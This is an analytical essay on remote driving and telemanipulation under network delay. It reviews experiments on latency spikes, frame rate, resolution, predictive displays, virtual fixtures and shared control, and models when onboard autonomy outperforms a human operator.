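Recent experiments often keep the delay constant to make the results easier to interpret. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated runs in which lane-keeping software, with no human operator, steered from delayed video. The software kept its lane reliably with delays of up to 150 ms, but its completion rate collapsed somewhere between 150 and 225 ms. A link that averages 140 ms but swings by 100 ms either way would repeatedly cross that threshold. The experiment did not include jitter or packet loss, so it does not show how long the software could stay above the threshold before leaving its lane.

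### An acceptable average with unacceptable spikes

Valascho and Czerniak, of the US Army's tank research centre, encountered irregular delay in 2011 while trying to control a ground vehicle over the internet. The vehicle and the operator's station each used a commercial 3G connection. Messages from the vehicle took 409 ms on average, but in 90 seconds the delay jumped 17 times to between 1.0 and 5.7 seconds. Although each jump lasted less than a second, the operator's video visibly lagged and paused.

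They suspected that video was piling up on the vehicle whenever a cellular connection dropped. Once the connection returned, the vehicle sent the whole backlog, although newer pictures had already made it worthless. So they changed the software to send video only while the connection was working. The average delay fell to 185 ms, and the remaining spikes reached 0.4 to 1.9 seconds. There were 11 of them in 1,090 messages, or about one in 100. (The Army report says one in 67, which doesn't match its own counts.)

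Valascho and Czerniak still found the vehicle difficult to control, although its average delay was now acceptable by the standard of earlier informal tests. In those tests, with small vehicles moving at up to 1 metre per second, a delay of 125 to 250 ms was noticeable but did not affect control, and only delays above 500 ms were unacceptable. Valascho and Czerniak blamed the remaining spikes in delay on key frames. To save bandwidth, a video encoder mostly sends only what has changed since the last picture, but it occasionally sends a complete picture, called a key frame, to keep the sender and receiver synchronised. A key frame is much larger than the frames around it, so it takes longer to transmit.

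Next they varied the size of the packets into which the system cuts its messages. Packets of at most 400 bytes did best. Of these, 95.5 per cent arrived within 250 ms between the vehicle and the server, and 98.3 per cent within 500 ms. On a feed of 20 packets a second, the remaining 1.7 per cent means that about one packet every three seconds takes more than half a second.

The vehicle was connected but stationary during these measurements, so the judgment about control is the engineers' impression rather than the result of a driving test. The 3G figures are also out of date. The point about averages should still hold, because any link that sometimes stalls can have a low average delay and still disrupt driving every few seconds.

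Some of the variation in delay comes from the vehicle itself. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* compared the steering an operator commanded with the steering the car carried out over about 250 seconds. The delay was usually low but reached 750 ms, in which time a car at 20 km/h travels 4.2 metres. The paper attributes the delay mainly to the steering system, so a perfect radio link would not have removed it.

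### Waiting for late pictures or dropping them

A buffer can make an irregular delay constant, but longer, for the operator. The receiver holds each picture until it reaches a set age and then shows it, so pictures that arrive quickly wait longer than slow ones.

In the Army's figures, 4.5 per cent of packets still arrive too late if the receiver holds packets until they are 250 ms old. Holding them until 500 ms cuts this to 1.7 per cent but doubles the delay for all the rest. In the simple steering model, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and no other delays, the limit on how hard the operator can correct falls from 3.1 radians per second with the shorter buffer to 2.1 with the longer one, so recovering fewer than 3 packets in 100 would lower the limit by a third.

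The alternative is to show the frames that arrive on time and discard late ones, so jitter causes missing frames. Valascho and Czerniak did something similar when they stopped the vehicle from sending stale video. This trade-off suits steering as long as the gaps are short. The length of gap an operator can tolerate depends on what the vehicle does during it.

### Seeing the scene only now and then

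McCandlish tested very long gaps between views of the scene. His operators used two knobs to set the speed of a pair of simulated fingers, which picked up a block, carried it across the screen and put it in a hole. They saw the scene continuously in half of the conditions and for 0.6 seconds in every 4.3 in the other half. He combined each display with delays of 0, 0.27 and 3.2 seconds and with three levels of sluggishness in the fingers' response. Three engineering students, one of them McCandlish, did ten runs in each of the 18 conditions.

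He concludes in his abstract that intermittent vision did "not seem to impair the operator's performance". This is roughly true of the measure he cared about most, the number of commands. Averaged over all conditions, operators used 18.3 commands with continuous vision and 20.2 with intermittent vision, an increase of about 10 per cent. With the most sluggish response the increase was about 20 per cent, perhaps because a heavy block keeps moving while the operator cannot see it.

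The time they took tells a different story. The average run lasted 82 seconds with continuous vision and 105 seconds with intermittent vision, and the intermittent runs were slower at every combination of delay and sluggishness, by 18 to 44 per cent. McCandlish had told his operators to use as few commands as they could and not to hurry, so they had every reason to wait for the next glimpse. Someone who wants to check the scene at a random moment has to wait, on average,

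$$\frac{3.7^2}{2 \times 4.3} \approx 1.6\ \text{s}$$

because the screen is dark for 3.7 seconds in every 4.3. About 15 such waits would account for the extra time, which is plausible for a task that takes about 20 commands.

McCandlish then replaced the moving glimpses with still pictures. A 0.6-second glimpse of live video lets an operator judge the block's speed and predict its movement during the dark period, but a still picture does not show speed. The first person he tested took 176 seconds with stills and 140 with moving glimpses, but did all the runs with stills first, so some of the difference may be practice. For two other people, the means differed by no more than 6 seconds, which was not statistically significant, and one of them preferred the stills because they were less confusing. McCandlish suggested that a low-capacity channel might be enough for remote manipulation, or that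 several operators could share one channel.

The result does not carry over to driving. An operator using move-and-wait looks at a scene that has stopped changing, so a picture from three seconds ago is as good as a live one. In McCandlish's task the fingers moved at no more than 0.23 inches per second, and they stopped when the operator set the knobs to zero. A vehicle at 10 metres per second covers 37 metres in 3.7 seconds of darkness. If the road begins to bend with a radius of 200 metres just as the picture disappears, and the operator holds the wheel straight, the vehicle ends up

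$$\frac{37^2}{2 \times 200} \approx 3.4\ \text{m}$$

to the side of its proper path, in the next lane or the ditch.

The operator needs the last picture to show all the ground the vehicle will cross before the next one arrives, and needs that ground to stay clear. At 1 metre per second on an empty track, the vehicle crosses less than 4 metres between pictures, and almost any forward camera shows that much. At 10 metres per second among other traffic, no single picture is enough.

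### Frame rate

A low frame rate is the same problem on a shorter time scale. At $f$ frames per second, each picture stays on the screen for $1/f$ seconds, so on average it is $1/(2f)$ seconds older than it would be on a continuous feed. This adds 250 ms at 2 frames per second, 125 ms at 4, about 63 ms at 8 and about 31 ms at 16. Each doubling of the frame rate removes half as much delay as the one before. The experiments in the 2006 Army review mostly show the same diminishing gains.

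| Task | Frames per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a ground vehicle | 30 down to 7.5 | No loss found |
| Driving a ground vehicle along a course and identifying targets | 16, 8, 4 and 2 | Slower and more demanding at 4 and 2; no significant difference in navigation errors, target identification or situation awareness |
| Tracking | 28 down to 1 | No significant loss from 28 to 14; worse at 7 and below |
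| Manipulating objects | 6 and below | Significantly worse at 5 to 6; almost impossible below 3 |
| Acquiring targets | 5 | Somewhat worse, but not significantly |

In the second row's experiment, drivers made no more errors at 2 frames per second than at 16, but they took longer, probably because they slowed down to stay accurate, as people do with a fixed delay. The experimenters recommended at least 8 frames per second for ground vehicles. Other researchers in the review put the minimum at 10 frames per second for virtual environments, because people judge speed and motion less accurately at lower rates.

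Mellinkoff, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations*, looked for the minimum frame rate for exploring unfamiliar ground, so that astronauts in orbit could control a rover on the far side of the Moon. They scattered 216 painted rocks over a crater-like site in Colorado, with three rocks for each combination of colour and symbol. Three operators in a tent, who could see only the feeds from the rover's two cameras, drove around until they found a specified kind of rock. A short trial pointed to the range between 4 and 6 frames per second, and the main experiment then compared three rates.

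| Frames per second | Searches | Average time to find the rock | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 125 s | 114 s |
| 5 | 51 | 151 s | 118 s |
| 4 | 54 | 240 s | 205 s |

Search times at 4 frames per second were significantly longer than at 5 or 6, and varied far more. The difference between 5 and 6 was not significant. Mellinkoff and colleagues conclude that 5 frames per second is a threshold and advise against operating below it.

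The data support a loss at 4 frames per second better than they support a threshold. Going from 6 to 5 frames per second added 27 seconds to the search, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 19 seconds faster to 73 seconds slower, so a considerable loss may already occur there. Going from 5 to 4 added 88 seconds, but search times varied so much that this increase is not significantly larger than the previous one. A steady decline would fit the results nearly as well as a threshold. Between 5 and 4 frames per second, the interval between pictures grew by only 50 ms, yet search time rose by more than half. The extra age of the picture seems too small to explain this on its own.

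In a second experiment, Mellinkoff and colleagues kept the frame rate at 5 frames per second and added delay. Two operators averaged 188 seconds per search when the delay was at most 0.4 seconds, and 470 seconds when it was 2.6 seconds, the shortest possible round-trip time between Earth and the far side of the Moon by relay satellite. If the operators waited for the picture after each movement, each wait would last 2.2 seconds longer, and the extra 282 seconds would correspond to about 130 waits per search. Operators could not drive for thirty seconds between pauses on such a link, even with nothing on the site moving.

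### Resolution and field of view

Resolution is the number of pixels in a picture, and field of view is the angle the picture covers. Together they determine how much of the scene the operator sees and in how much detail. A camera with 640 pixels across a 60-degree view has about 11 pixels per degree. A person half a metre wide and 50 metres away spans 0.57 degrees, or about 6 pixels. That may be enough to notice that something is there, but hardly enough to see what the person is carrying. With a 20-degree lens, the same person is about 18 pixels wide, and the link carries no extra data.

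A narrow lens is a disadvantage on bends. According to the Army review, drivers steer through a curve by looking at the point where the inside edge of the road seems to turn back, and they have to find it one or two seconds before they reach the bend. For a vehicle following a curve of 50 metres' radius, 1.75 metres from the inside edge, this point lies about 15 degrees to the side. A 60-degree view includes the point because it extends 30 degrees each way, but a 20-degree view extends only 10 degrees each way and misses it.

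The review also found that people with a narrow view were worse at detecting targets and working out where they were. With a narrow view, drivers misjudged speed, time to collision and the start of sharp curves, and often began to turn too early. A wide view helped them turn and find their way in unfamiliar terrain, but it compressed the scene. Drivers felt they were going faster, so they slowed down, and the distortion and lost detail increased their workload and motion sickness. One research group concluded that the best display for driving would show the scene at its natural size and let the driver change the field of view electronically.

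Some failures have little to do with picture quality. At the World Trade Center in 2001, a rescue robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator could not work out why from the robot's own video. At Sandia National Laboratories, operators drove vehicles on evenly sloping ground that looked level on the screen, and some rolled over. Sharper video would probably not have helped, because the robot's camera was pointing the wrong way and the vehicles' cameras had nothing level in view for comparison.

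Resolution seems to matter less than frame rate for work with a robot arm. Mellinkoff and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment on undersea tasks such as bolting, opening valves and connecting hoses. Operators could manage with low resolution and few shades of grey, but below 5 frames per second their performance became much worse and more erratic. However, some operators of bomb-disposal robots complained to a researcher that flat black-and-white video made it very difficult to handle small objects outdoors, especially in bright sun and shadow.

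### Dividing up a narrow link

A designer with a narrow link has to decide which of these qualities to give up. A video stream of 640 by 480 pixels at 15 frames per second, compressed to 0.1 bit per pixel, needs

$$640 \times 480 \times 15 \times 0.1 = 460{,}800\ \text{bits per second}$$

or about 460 kilobits per second. Suppose jamming or distance reduces the link to a quarter of that, 115 kilobits per second. The designer can keep the full picture and cut the frame rate to 3.75, keep the frame rate and cut the picture to a quarter of the pixels, or cut both by half.

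| | Full link | Fewer frames | Fewer pixels | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 15 | 3.75 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Picture size in pixels | 640 × 480 | 640 × 480 | 320 × 240 | about 450 × 340 |
| Distance between pictures at 5 m/s | 0.33 m | 1.33 m | 0.33 m | 0.67 m |
| Average age the frame rate adds | 33 ms | 133 ms | 33 ms | 67 ms |
| Width of a person at 50 m, 60-degree view | 6 pixels | 6 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |

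The experiments are evidence against steering at 3.75 frames per second. Drivers were slower at 4 frames per second, and the rover operators took much longer to search. The experiments give no clear reason to prefer 15, because driving was no worse at 7.5. Halving both the frame rate and the number of pixels looks like the best choice for most driving, since it keeps the frame rate close to the recommended 8 and gives the driver twice as many pixels for spotting a ditch or a wire as the 15 frames per second option.

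Resolution matters more than frame rate for recognising a target. Target identification did not differ significantly between 2 and 16 frames per second in the Army review, and McCandlish's operators managed with still images. The non-significant result is only weak evidence of no difference, but a person 3 pixels wide stays 3 pixels wide at any frame rate. If the vehicle can stop, it can send a single still with ten times as many bits per pixel, which takes 2.7 seconds on the reduced link. An operator could drive using coarse, fast video and then stop to look at a sharp still.

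In the rover searches, operators had to drive to the rocks before they could read the symbols. This need to drive may be why frame rate mattered so much in what looks like a recognition task.

The arithmetic assumes that every pixel takes the same number of bits, which real compression does not guarantee. An encoder saves data by sending the changes between frames. At a lower frame rate, each frame differs more from the last, so sending a quarter of the frames takes more than a quarter of the data. Movement also increases the amount of data. Mellinkoff and colleagues report that H.264, a common compression standard, saves 70 to 93 per cent depending on the motion in the video. Their uncompressed stream of 36.9 megabits per second would shrink to 2.6 at best and 11 at worst. The video is therefore likely to need the most data when the vehicle is bouncing over rough ground, which is also when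 the driver most needs the picture.

Compression can also bring back the jitter on a narrow link. At 15 frames per second and 115 kilobits per second, an average frame has about 7,700 bits. A key frame ten times that size takes two-thirds of a second to send, and everything behind it has to wait. Engineers can send key frames less often, but then a lost packet may corrupt the picture until the next key frame arrives.

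Following a moving target is the hardest case because it needs both a high frame rate and fine detail. Tracking got worse at 7 frames per second, so an operator following a motorcycle through a town needs to keep the frame rate up, but lowering the resolution instead makes it hard to tell one motorcycle from another. A 20-degree lens restores the detail without using more bandwidth. With that lens, a person at 50 metres is 9 pixels wide even at 320 by 240 pixels. But a motorcycle that turns a corner leaves a narrow view sooner than a wide one, and the operator then has to search for it.

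## Displays and controls that compensate for delay

Sharper or smoother video is still delayed. Designers cannot shorten the signal's travel time, but they can compensate for part of the delay. A predictive display shows the vehicle's estimated current position. A virtual fixture guides the operator's hand with forces that do not depend on the link, and shared control lets the vehicle avoid obstacles while the person steers. The more delay these methods compensate for, the longer a person can keep steering before autonomy becomes the better choice.

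### How a predictive display works

The operator's station can estimate where the vehicle is now from the vehicle's last report and a log of every command the operator has sent. Suppose commands take 0.3 seconds to reach a vehicle, and its reports take 0.6 seconds to come back. The vehicle was driving straight at 10 metres per second when the operator turned the wheel 0.6 seconds ago, commanding a turn of 20 degrees per second.

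1. The computer starts from the last report, which is 0.6 seconds old and shows the vehicle going straight.
2. It replays the commands that have reached the vehicle since then. The steering command arrived 0.3 seconds ago, so the vehicle has driven 3 metres straight and 3 metres along a curve. It is now 6 metres ahead of its reported position, 0.16 metres to the side, and has turned 6 degrees.
3. It replays the commands still on their way. Anything the operator does now will take effect in 0.3 seconds, when the vehicle will be 0.63 metres to the side and will have turned 12 degrees. For steering, this position is more useful than the present one.
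4. It draws the result, either as a shadow vehicle on the delayed picture or by reshaping the picture to look as it would from the estimated position.
5. When the next report arrives, it starts again from there, so errors build up only over the length of the delay.

Reshaping the picture is harder than drawing a shadow, because the new viewpoint includes places the camera has not yet seen. In *Predictive Displays for High Latency Teleoperation*, Brudnak used a detailed model of the vehicle to run the display and reported a significant improvement over driving with the raw delay. Brudnak then added camera stabilisation and a way to fill the holes in the picture, and tested the display in two experiments with 12 people each.

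A good prediction shows operators the effect of their own commands at once. In the simple steering model, their reaction time is then the only delay that can still cause instability. They still learn late about anything their commands did not cause, such as a gust or a rut. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* therefore uses prediction to compensate for the lag and filters the late feedback so that corrections stay slow enough for stability.

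### A test with a fast military truck

A display that replays commands needs a model of how the vehicle responds to them, and an accurate one may not exist. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, tested a predictor that does without a full model. If $y$ is a quantity such as the vehicle's speed, $\hat{y}$ the estimate of it and $\tau$ the one-way delay, then

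$$\frac{d\hat{y}(t)}{dt} = \frac{dy}{dt}(t-\tau) + \lambda\,\big[\,y(t-\tau) - \hat{y}(t-\tau)\,\big]$$

The first term changes the estimate at the rate in the latest report. The second corrects the estimate in proportion to its error $\tau$ seconds ago, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With a constant delay, the estimate is stable only if $\lambda\tau$ stays below $\pi/2$, the same limit that applies to an operator steering with a delay.

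Zheng and colleagues put one predictor at each end of the link. The one at the operator's station estimated the vehicle's speed, position and heading, and the one on the vehicle estimated the driver's current wheel and pedal inputs. In a second version, they averaged the predicted heading with one calculated from the driver's steering commands and a simple model of the steering. They chose heading because drivers in a pilot study had noticed heading errors most.

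The experiment used a simulated military truck on an 810-metre track with six bends. Drivers had to finish as fast as possible while staying as close as possible to the centreline, as a crew might do to limit its exposure or stay in another vehicle's tracks. Zheng and colleagues analysed results from 19 of the 22 participants, each of whom drove 21 runs after an hour of training. Commands took 0.3 seconds to reach the truck, and the view from the truck took 0.6 seconds to reach the driver.

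| | No delay | Delay, no prediction | Delay, predictors | Delay, predictors and steering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 60.1 s | 63.4 s | 62.8 s | 61.8 s |
| Average distance from the centreline | 0.77 m | 1.68 m | 1.36 m | 1.16 m |
| Average steering-wheel angle | 36.6° | 44.7° | 39.6° | 39.0° |

(The figures combine the averages for 8 skilled and 11 less skilled drivers. The distances are the area between the truck's path and the centreline, which is what Zheng and colleagues measured, divided by the length of the track.)

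The fuller version recovered nearly half the time and almost 60 per cent of the accuracy lost to delay, and removed 70 per cent of the extra steering. Drivers still strayed 50 per cent further from the centreline than they did with no delay. One reason is that the predictor at the operator's station made up only 0.3 of the 0.6 seconds of delay in the reports, because predictions further ahead follow quick changes less well.

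The conditions favoured the predictors. Both ends of the link ran on one computer, and the predictors received the exact delay of every message. The simulator drew the view from the predicted position directly, so the picture had no missing areas, and nothing else moved on the track. However, Zheng and colleagues counted only runs in which the driver averaged at least 25 miles per hour, kept the truck from tipping and did not leave the track for more than five seconds. If driving without prediction caused more of these failures, the averages understate how much prediction helps.

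They also found no significant difference between a constant delay and a varying one. But the standard deviation of the varying delay was less than a tenth of its average, so the result does not apply to a link that stalls for a second at a time.

### Making the vehicle follow the drawing

Prediction goes wrong when the vehicle does not respond as expected. On soft ground the wheels slip, so a vehicle covers less distance than its commands imply. If a predictor ignores 10 per cent slip at 5 metres per second, it places the vehicle 0.45 metres too far ahead after 0.9 seconds. *Physics-Informed LSTM-Based Delay Compensation Framework for Teleoperated UGVs* (Abubakar, Zweiri and colleagues, 2024) presents a predictor for this problem that combines physics with a neural network, designed for slow vehicles on soft terrain such as the Moon's.

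The alternative is to make the vehicle do what the display shows. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a system in which the operator drives with a wheel and pedals, and the vehicle automatically follows the path the operator intends. The vehicle's own controller corrects for slip without waiting for the link. *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques* applies a similar idea to a simulated underwater vehicle, which 18 people steered through an obstacle course. The onboard controller kept the vehicle on the trajectory shown to the operator, which improved performance.

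The difficulty is working out the path the operator intends to take. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles*, infer it from where the operator is looking, since drivers look at the road they are about to take. In a simulator, their method significantly improved control and reduced mental burden at delays above 200 ms, and did much better than a version without eye tracking. The method can compensate for a delay only if it predicts the path further ahead than the delay lasts. For delays of more than a few seconds, the operator would need to know the whole route in advance, which amounts to supervisory control.

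### Virtual fixtures

Rosenberg (1993), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, proposed a control that pushes back, for instance when a remote operator's hand drifts from a planned path. It would help the operator in the way a ruler helps people draw a straighter line while watching the pencil less closely. The guide exists only at the operator's end, so the operator feels it immediately, however slow the link is.

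Rosenberg had six people use a remote robot arm to move a peg from one hole to another, with delays of 0, 250 and 450 ms. They wore an exoskeleton, a frame that measured their arm movements, and saw the robot through a camera. The guides were real acrylic sheets rather than software. They were mounted out of sight where the task board seemed to be, and the exoskeleton's handle slid along them. Rosenberg wanted to test the idea without the limits of the force-feedback equipment of the time, so the results show what a near-perfect guide can do.

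| Guide | No delay | 250 ms | 450 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 s | 1.73 s (+36%) | 1.84 s (+44%) |
| Flat surface for the idle hand to rest on | 1.08 s | 1.34 s (+25%) | 1.54 s (+43%) |
| Walls that lead the hand to the hole and stop it there | 1.08 s | 1.19 s (+10%) | 1.10 s (+2%) |
| Walls that lead the hand to the hole and funnel the peg in | 1.04 s | 1.08 s (+4%) | 1.06 s (+2%) |

With the best guide, the remaining losses of 4 and 2 per cent were not statistically significant, and people using it at 450 ms were faster than unaided people with no delay. Recordings of hand movements suggest why. Without a guide, people hesitated slightly before inserting the peg when there was no delay, paused at 250 ms and paused several times at 450 ms. With the funnel, people did not pause, because they could feel that the peg was in the right place and did not have to wait for the picture.

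Six people are too few to rule out a modest loss. The schedule also lists the delays in the same order for every session, from none up to 450 ms. If Rosenberg tested them in that order, practice with each new guide may have hidden some of the delay's effect. Practice might also explain why people using the walls that stop the hand were faster at 450 ms than at 250 ms. Rosenberg's explanation is that a longer delay makes it easier to ignore the picture and concentrate on touch.

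Rosenberg argues that virtual fixtures suit unfamiliar places because, unlike predictive displays, they need no model of the remote site. This is true of a general-purpose ruler, but the walls that nearly eliminated the loss led straight to the hole, so their builder had to know where it was. The surface that gave no information about the hole's location helped little at 250 ms and hardly at all at 450 ms. The equivalent for a vehicle would be a steering wheel that resists leaving a mapped road. It would help on that road, but it would also guide the operator towards a truck that had broken down there an hour earlier.

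*Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) tests a control method that scales the operator's hand movements to suit the individual. The method substantially reduced workload in simulation. In a Sim2Real setting, which usually means moving a method from simulation to a real robot, workload was no lower overall with assistance than without it, although personal scaling did better than generic scaling. The evidence for predictive displays also comes largely from simulators, so their benefits may shrink outside simulation too.

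### Shared control

A predictive display corrects the operator's view for delay. Under shared control, software on board the vehicle checks each command against the vehicle's own sensors and alters any command that would cause a collision. The commands still arrive late, but the software has current information about obstacles.

The Automotive Research Center's *Teleoperation with Semi-Autonomous Behaviors and Latency* describes a University of Michigan project, run with the US Army from 2014 to 2016, on how semi-autonomous help interacts with delay. In the main experiment, 20 people drove a simulated robot around a yard full of obstacles, looking for small lettered boxes. The robot could sense obstacles within 4 metres but could not recognise the boxes, so the operator had to choose where to search. Several times a second, the software ruled out movements it predicted would end in a collision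 and chose the remaining one closest to the operator's command. The round-trip delay was either 400 or 800 ms.

Shared control reduced collisions at delays of both 400 and 800 ms, and by more at 800 ms. It also increased the area people searched, considerably at 800 ms but barely at 400 ms. Delay still affected the area searched about four times as much as shared control did. Some collisions remained because the software used a simplified model of how the robot moved. They were more common when it looked half a second ahead than when it looked one second ahead, and looking further made little difference.

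In a second experiment with 20 people, the Michigan team moved the software from the robot to the operator's station. The projected path on the screen responded instantly, but the software received information about the robot and the obstacles late. People searched less ground and hit more obstacles than with the software on board. But with a 400 ms delay, more of them strongly agreed that they could easily control events with this version. A control that feels responsive can make the operator overconfident, so designers should not rely on operators' impressions alone.

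The team also tried letting people steer a moving target point that the robot followed. This cut the area searched by about 6.5 per cent, as much as doubling the delay did. People found the point hard to place with a game controller because it moved at once but the robot followed later. More automation does not necessarily help if the operator has to control it through an awkward interface.

### What prediction cannot reach

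All these measurements come from delays of less than a second, and prediction gets worse quickly as the delay grows. If the vehicle accelerates in a way the predictor did not include, the predicted position is wrong by half the acceleration times the square of the delay. At 3 metres per second squared, the error is 0.4 metres after half a second, 1.5 metres after 1 second and 6 metres after 2. Ordinary driving produces this much acceleration, for example when a car takes a curve of 33 metres' radius at 10 metres per second.

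The station can predict most of the acceleration of the operator's own vehicle because it has a log of the operator's commands. If the model accounts for 90 per cent of an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the remaining 0.3 metres per second squared produces a position error of 0.15 metres after 1 second and 0.6 metres after 2 seconds. A slow rover accelerates so gently that prediction remains useful over delays of several seconds.

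The station has no log of an opponent's commands. It can assume that a steady turn will continue, which may be enough for a target that does not know anyone is watching. An opponent who is trying to escape can change the turn at any moment, and the prediction then misses the whole change. If the change is 3 metres per second squared, the error after 2 seconds is back to 6 metres, ten times the error for the operator's own vehicle. Better modelling of the opponent's machine narrows down what the opponent could do, but not which option they will choose.

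A reshaped picture can also conceal the delay. It moves the viewpoint to where the operator's vehicle is now, but other moving objects stay where the camera last recorded them. With a video delay of 0.6 seconds, a car crossing the road at 10 metres per second appears 6 metres behind its true position, in a view that otherwise looks current. A shadow vehicle drawn on the old picture is less natural to drive with, but it at least reminds the operator that the rest of the scene is out of date.

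Virtual fixtures are accurate only while the objects they were built around stay still. Shared control handles movement best because the vehicle's own sensors may be only a tenth of a second behind, and in that time the same unexpected acceleration produces an error of 1.5 centimetres. But shared control helps only with avoiding collisions. An operator who is following a motorcycle through a town and loses sight of it still has to decide which street to search, using a delayed image.

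All three methods depend on reports and commands getting through, and an outage stops both. Without new reports to correct the prediction, even a remaining acceleration error of 0.3 metres per second squared grows to a position error of 15 metres in 10 seconds. Because commands cannot reach the vehicle, even a perfect display would only let the operator watch an estimate. A predictor on the vehicle could continue the operator's last steering movement for a fraction of a second, but it cannot supply a decision that the operator has not yet made.

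Suppose an operator is driving a truck towards a river crossing when the link fails for two minutes and a crowd gathers on the bridge. The predictive display still shows an empty bridge, and a virtual fixture can guide only the operator's hand, whose movements no longer reach the truck. Shared control may stop the truck before it hits anyone, but it cannot determine whether the people are fleeing civilians or an ambush, or whether the truck should wait, turn back or look for another crossing. A person could judge that from a few seconds of video, but without it the truck's next action depends on instructions it received before the link failed.

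## When delay makes autonomy the better choice

A longer delay makes the operator slower and less accurate, but it does not affect onboard software, which works from the vehicle's own sensors. Therefore, for a task that both can do, there is usually a delay beyond which the software does it better. The length of that delay depends mostly on how often the software fails and how serious a failure would be.

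### Experiments with delay and automation

In *An investigation of real world control of robotic assets under communication latency*, Luck, McDermott, Allender and Russell (2006) compared four levels of automation on a real ground robot. People steered it entirely by hand, steered it with a guard against collisions, let it avoid obstacles by itself, or let it do all the driving. Two experiments varied the length of the delay, whether it stayed constant, and whether it held up the commands or the video. With more automation, people finished faster and made fewer errors, and delay hurt their performance less.

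The experiment is good evidence that autonomy's advantage grows with delay, because it varied both autonomy and delay on a real machine. It does not give a general figure for the delay at which autonomy becomes the better choice. A robot that avoids boxes in a corridor may stop in long grass, which a laser scanner can register as a wall, and there the operator might do better even with a long delay.

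In *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) count Luck's work among eight experiments on delay. They expect automation to reduce the number of actions an operator must take more than it reduces the effort of seeing what is going on. If so, an operator supervising an autonomous robot over a delayed link still sees everything late but makes fewer decisions that depend on seeing it in time.

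The idea is much older than these robots. In McCandlish's 1967 simulation at MIT, the simulated fingers had some simple automatic programs, and in some runs the operator called these up one after another instead of steering with the knobs. McCandlish concluded that this had advantages when the task was difficult for a person to control directly.

Difficult tasks gain more from autonomy because they need more corrective movements, and the operator must wait after each one. A routine that replaces ten corrective movements with one command saves nine waits, or about 20 seconds if the delay is 2 seconds and the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds. A routine that replaces a single movement saves no waits, and the operator loses the time taken to choose it.

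Later engineers applied the same idea to longer delays. *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics* (O'Brien, 1996), another MIT thesis, presents a method in which the operator commands whole tasks and the robot controls its own movements. The method is meant for delays more than 40 times the robot's time constant, which is roughly how long the robot takes to respond to a command. For a robot that responds in a tenth of a second, that means delays over 4 seconds.

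Delays of a few seconds allow a mixture of remote control and autonomy. *Supervising Remote Humanoids Across Intermediate Time Delay* concerns robots on the Moon, where the delay is too long for ordinary remote control but too short to justify uploading a whole day's plan, as controllers do for Mars. In the proposed system, software at the operator's station predicts what the operator intends to do.

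*BLAST* (2016) describes a mix of autonomy and operator control for military ground vehicles on links with long delays and low bandwidth. The vehicle plans a path, the operator changes any part of it with hand gestures, and an onboard planner avoids obstacles. This lets the operator correct the path before the vehicle reaches it. At 5 metres per second, with a round-trip delay of 2 seconds and 3 seconds to make the gesture, the vehicle travels 25 metres before the change arrives, so the operator can correct the path 30 metres ahead but not 10 metres ahead.

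### The break-even delay

Suppose a robot has to reach a valve and close it. The operator needs 20 seconds apart from any waiting, and makes ten corrective movements, each of which adds a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and the round-trip delay $d$. By Sheridan and Ferrell's formula for move-and-wait, the operator takes

$$T = 20 + 10\,(0.2 + d) = 22 + 10d$$

seconds. The robot's software takes 30 seconds at any delay, but fails with probability $p$, and the operator then has to do the whole job. The average time is

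$$A = 30 + p\,(22 + 10d)$$

The software is faster on average when $A$ is less than $T$, which means when

$$d > \frac{3}{1-p} - 2.2$$

| Round-trip delay | Operator | Software that fails 1 time in 10 | Software that fails 3 times in 10 | Software that fails 5 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27 s | 33 s | 38 s | 44 s |
| 1 s | 32 s | 33 s | 40 s | 46 s |
| 2 s | 42 s | 34 s | 43 s | 51 s |
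| 4 s | 62 s | 36 s | 49 s | 61 s |
| Software is faster above | | 1.1 s | 2.1 s | 3.8 s |

The range Thirtyacre gives for aircraft on satellite links implies round trips of 0.5 to 2.0 seconds. Software that fails 3 times in 10 is never the better choice within that range. If it fails only 1 time in 10, it is the better choice over about the upper half, even with the same link and operator. The threshold in a rule such as "use autonomy above 2 seconds" therefore depends on the software's failure rate.

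The formula is least reliable at short delays because it assumes that the operator stops and waits. At delays below about 1 second, operators mostly keep steering, so their true time may be shorter or longer than the table shows. The break-even point of 1.1 seconds is close to that delay, so it is less certain than the other two.

Average time can also be the wrong measure. At a delay of 1.5 seconds, the operator takes 37 seconds every time. Software that fails 1 time in 10 takes 30 seconds when it succeeds and 67 when it fails, an average of about 34. If an enemy patrol will come round the corner in 45 seconds, the operator is the safer choice, even though the software is faster on average.

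However, the model measures only the time until the valve is closed, not how much of that time the operator spends working. Even with no delay, closing the valve by hand takes the operator 22 seconds. Suppose instructing the software takes 5 seconds, and the software fails 3 times in 10, leaving the operator to close the valve by hand. The operator then works for 5 + 0.3 × 22 = 11.6 seconds on average, about half as long. When an operator has other work, autonomy can be worth using even at delays where it is slower than manual control.

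The 2010 Army review by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment in which people searched for and fired on targets as a vehicle's gunner while also looking after a ground robot and answering messages. Doing several complex tasks at once worsened their performance. When the robot was semi-autonomous, they could concentrate on the harder tasks and intervene only when necessary.

### When the robot notices that it has failed

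So far the software has used its full 30 seconds before failing. Suppose instead that the robot can tell after 5 seconds that it will not manage, for instance because it cannot find the valve, and calls the operator at once. Then the average time is

$$A = 30\,(1-p) + p\,(5 + 22 + 10d)$$

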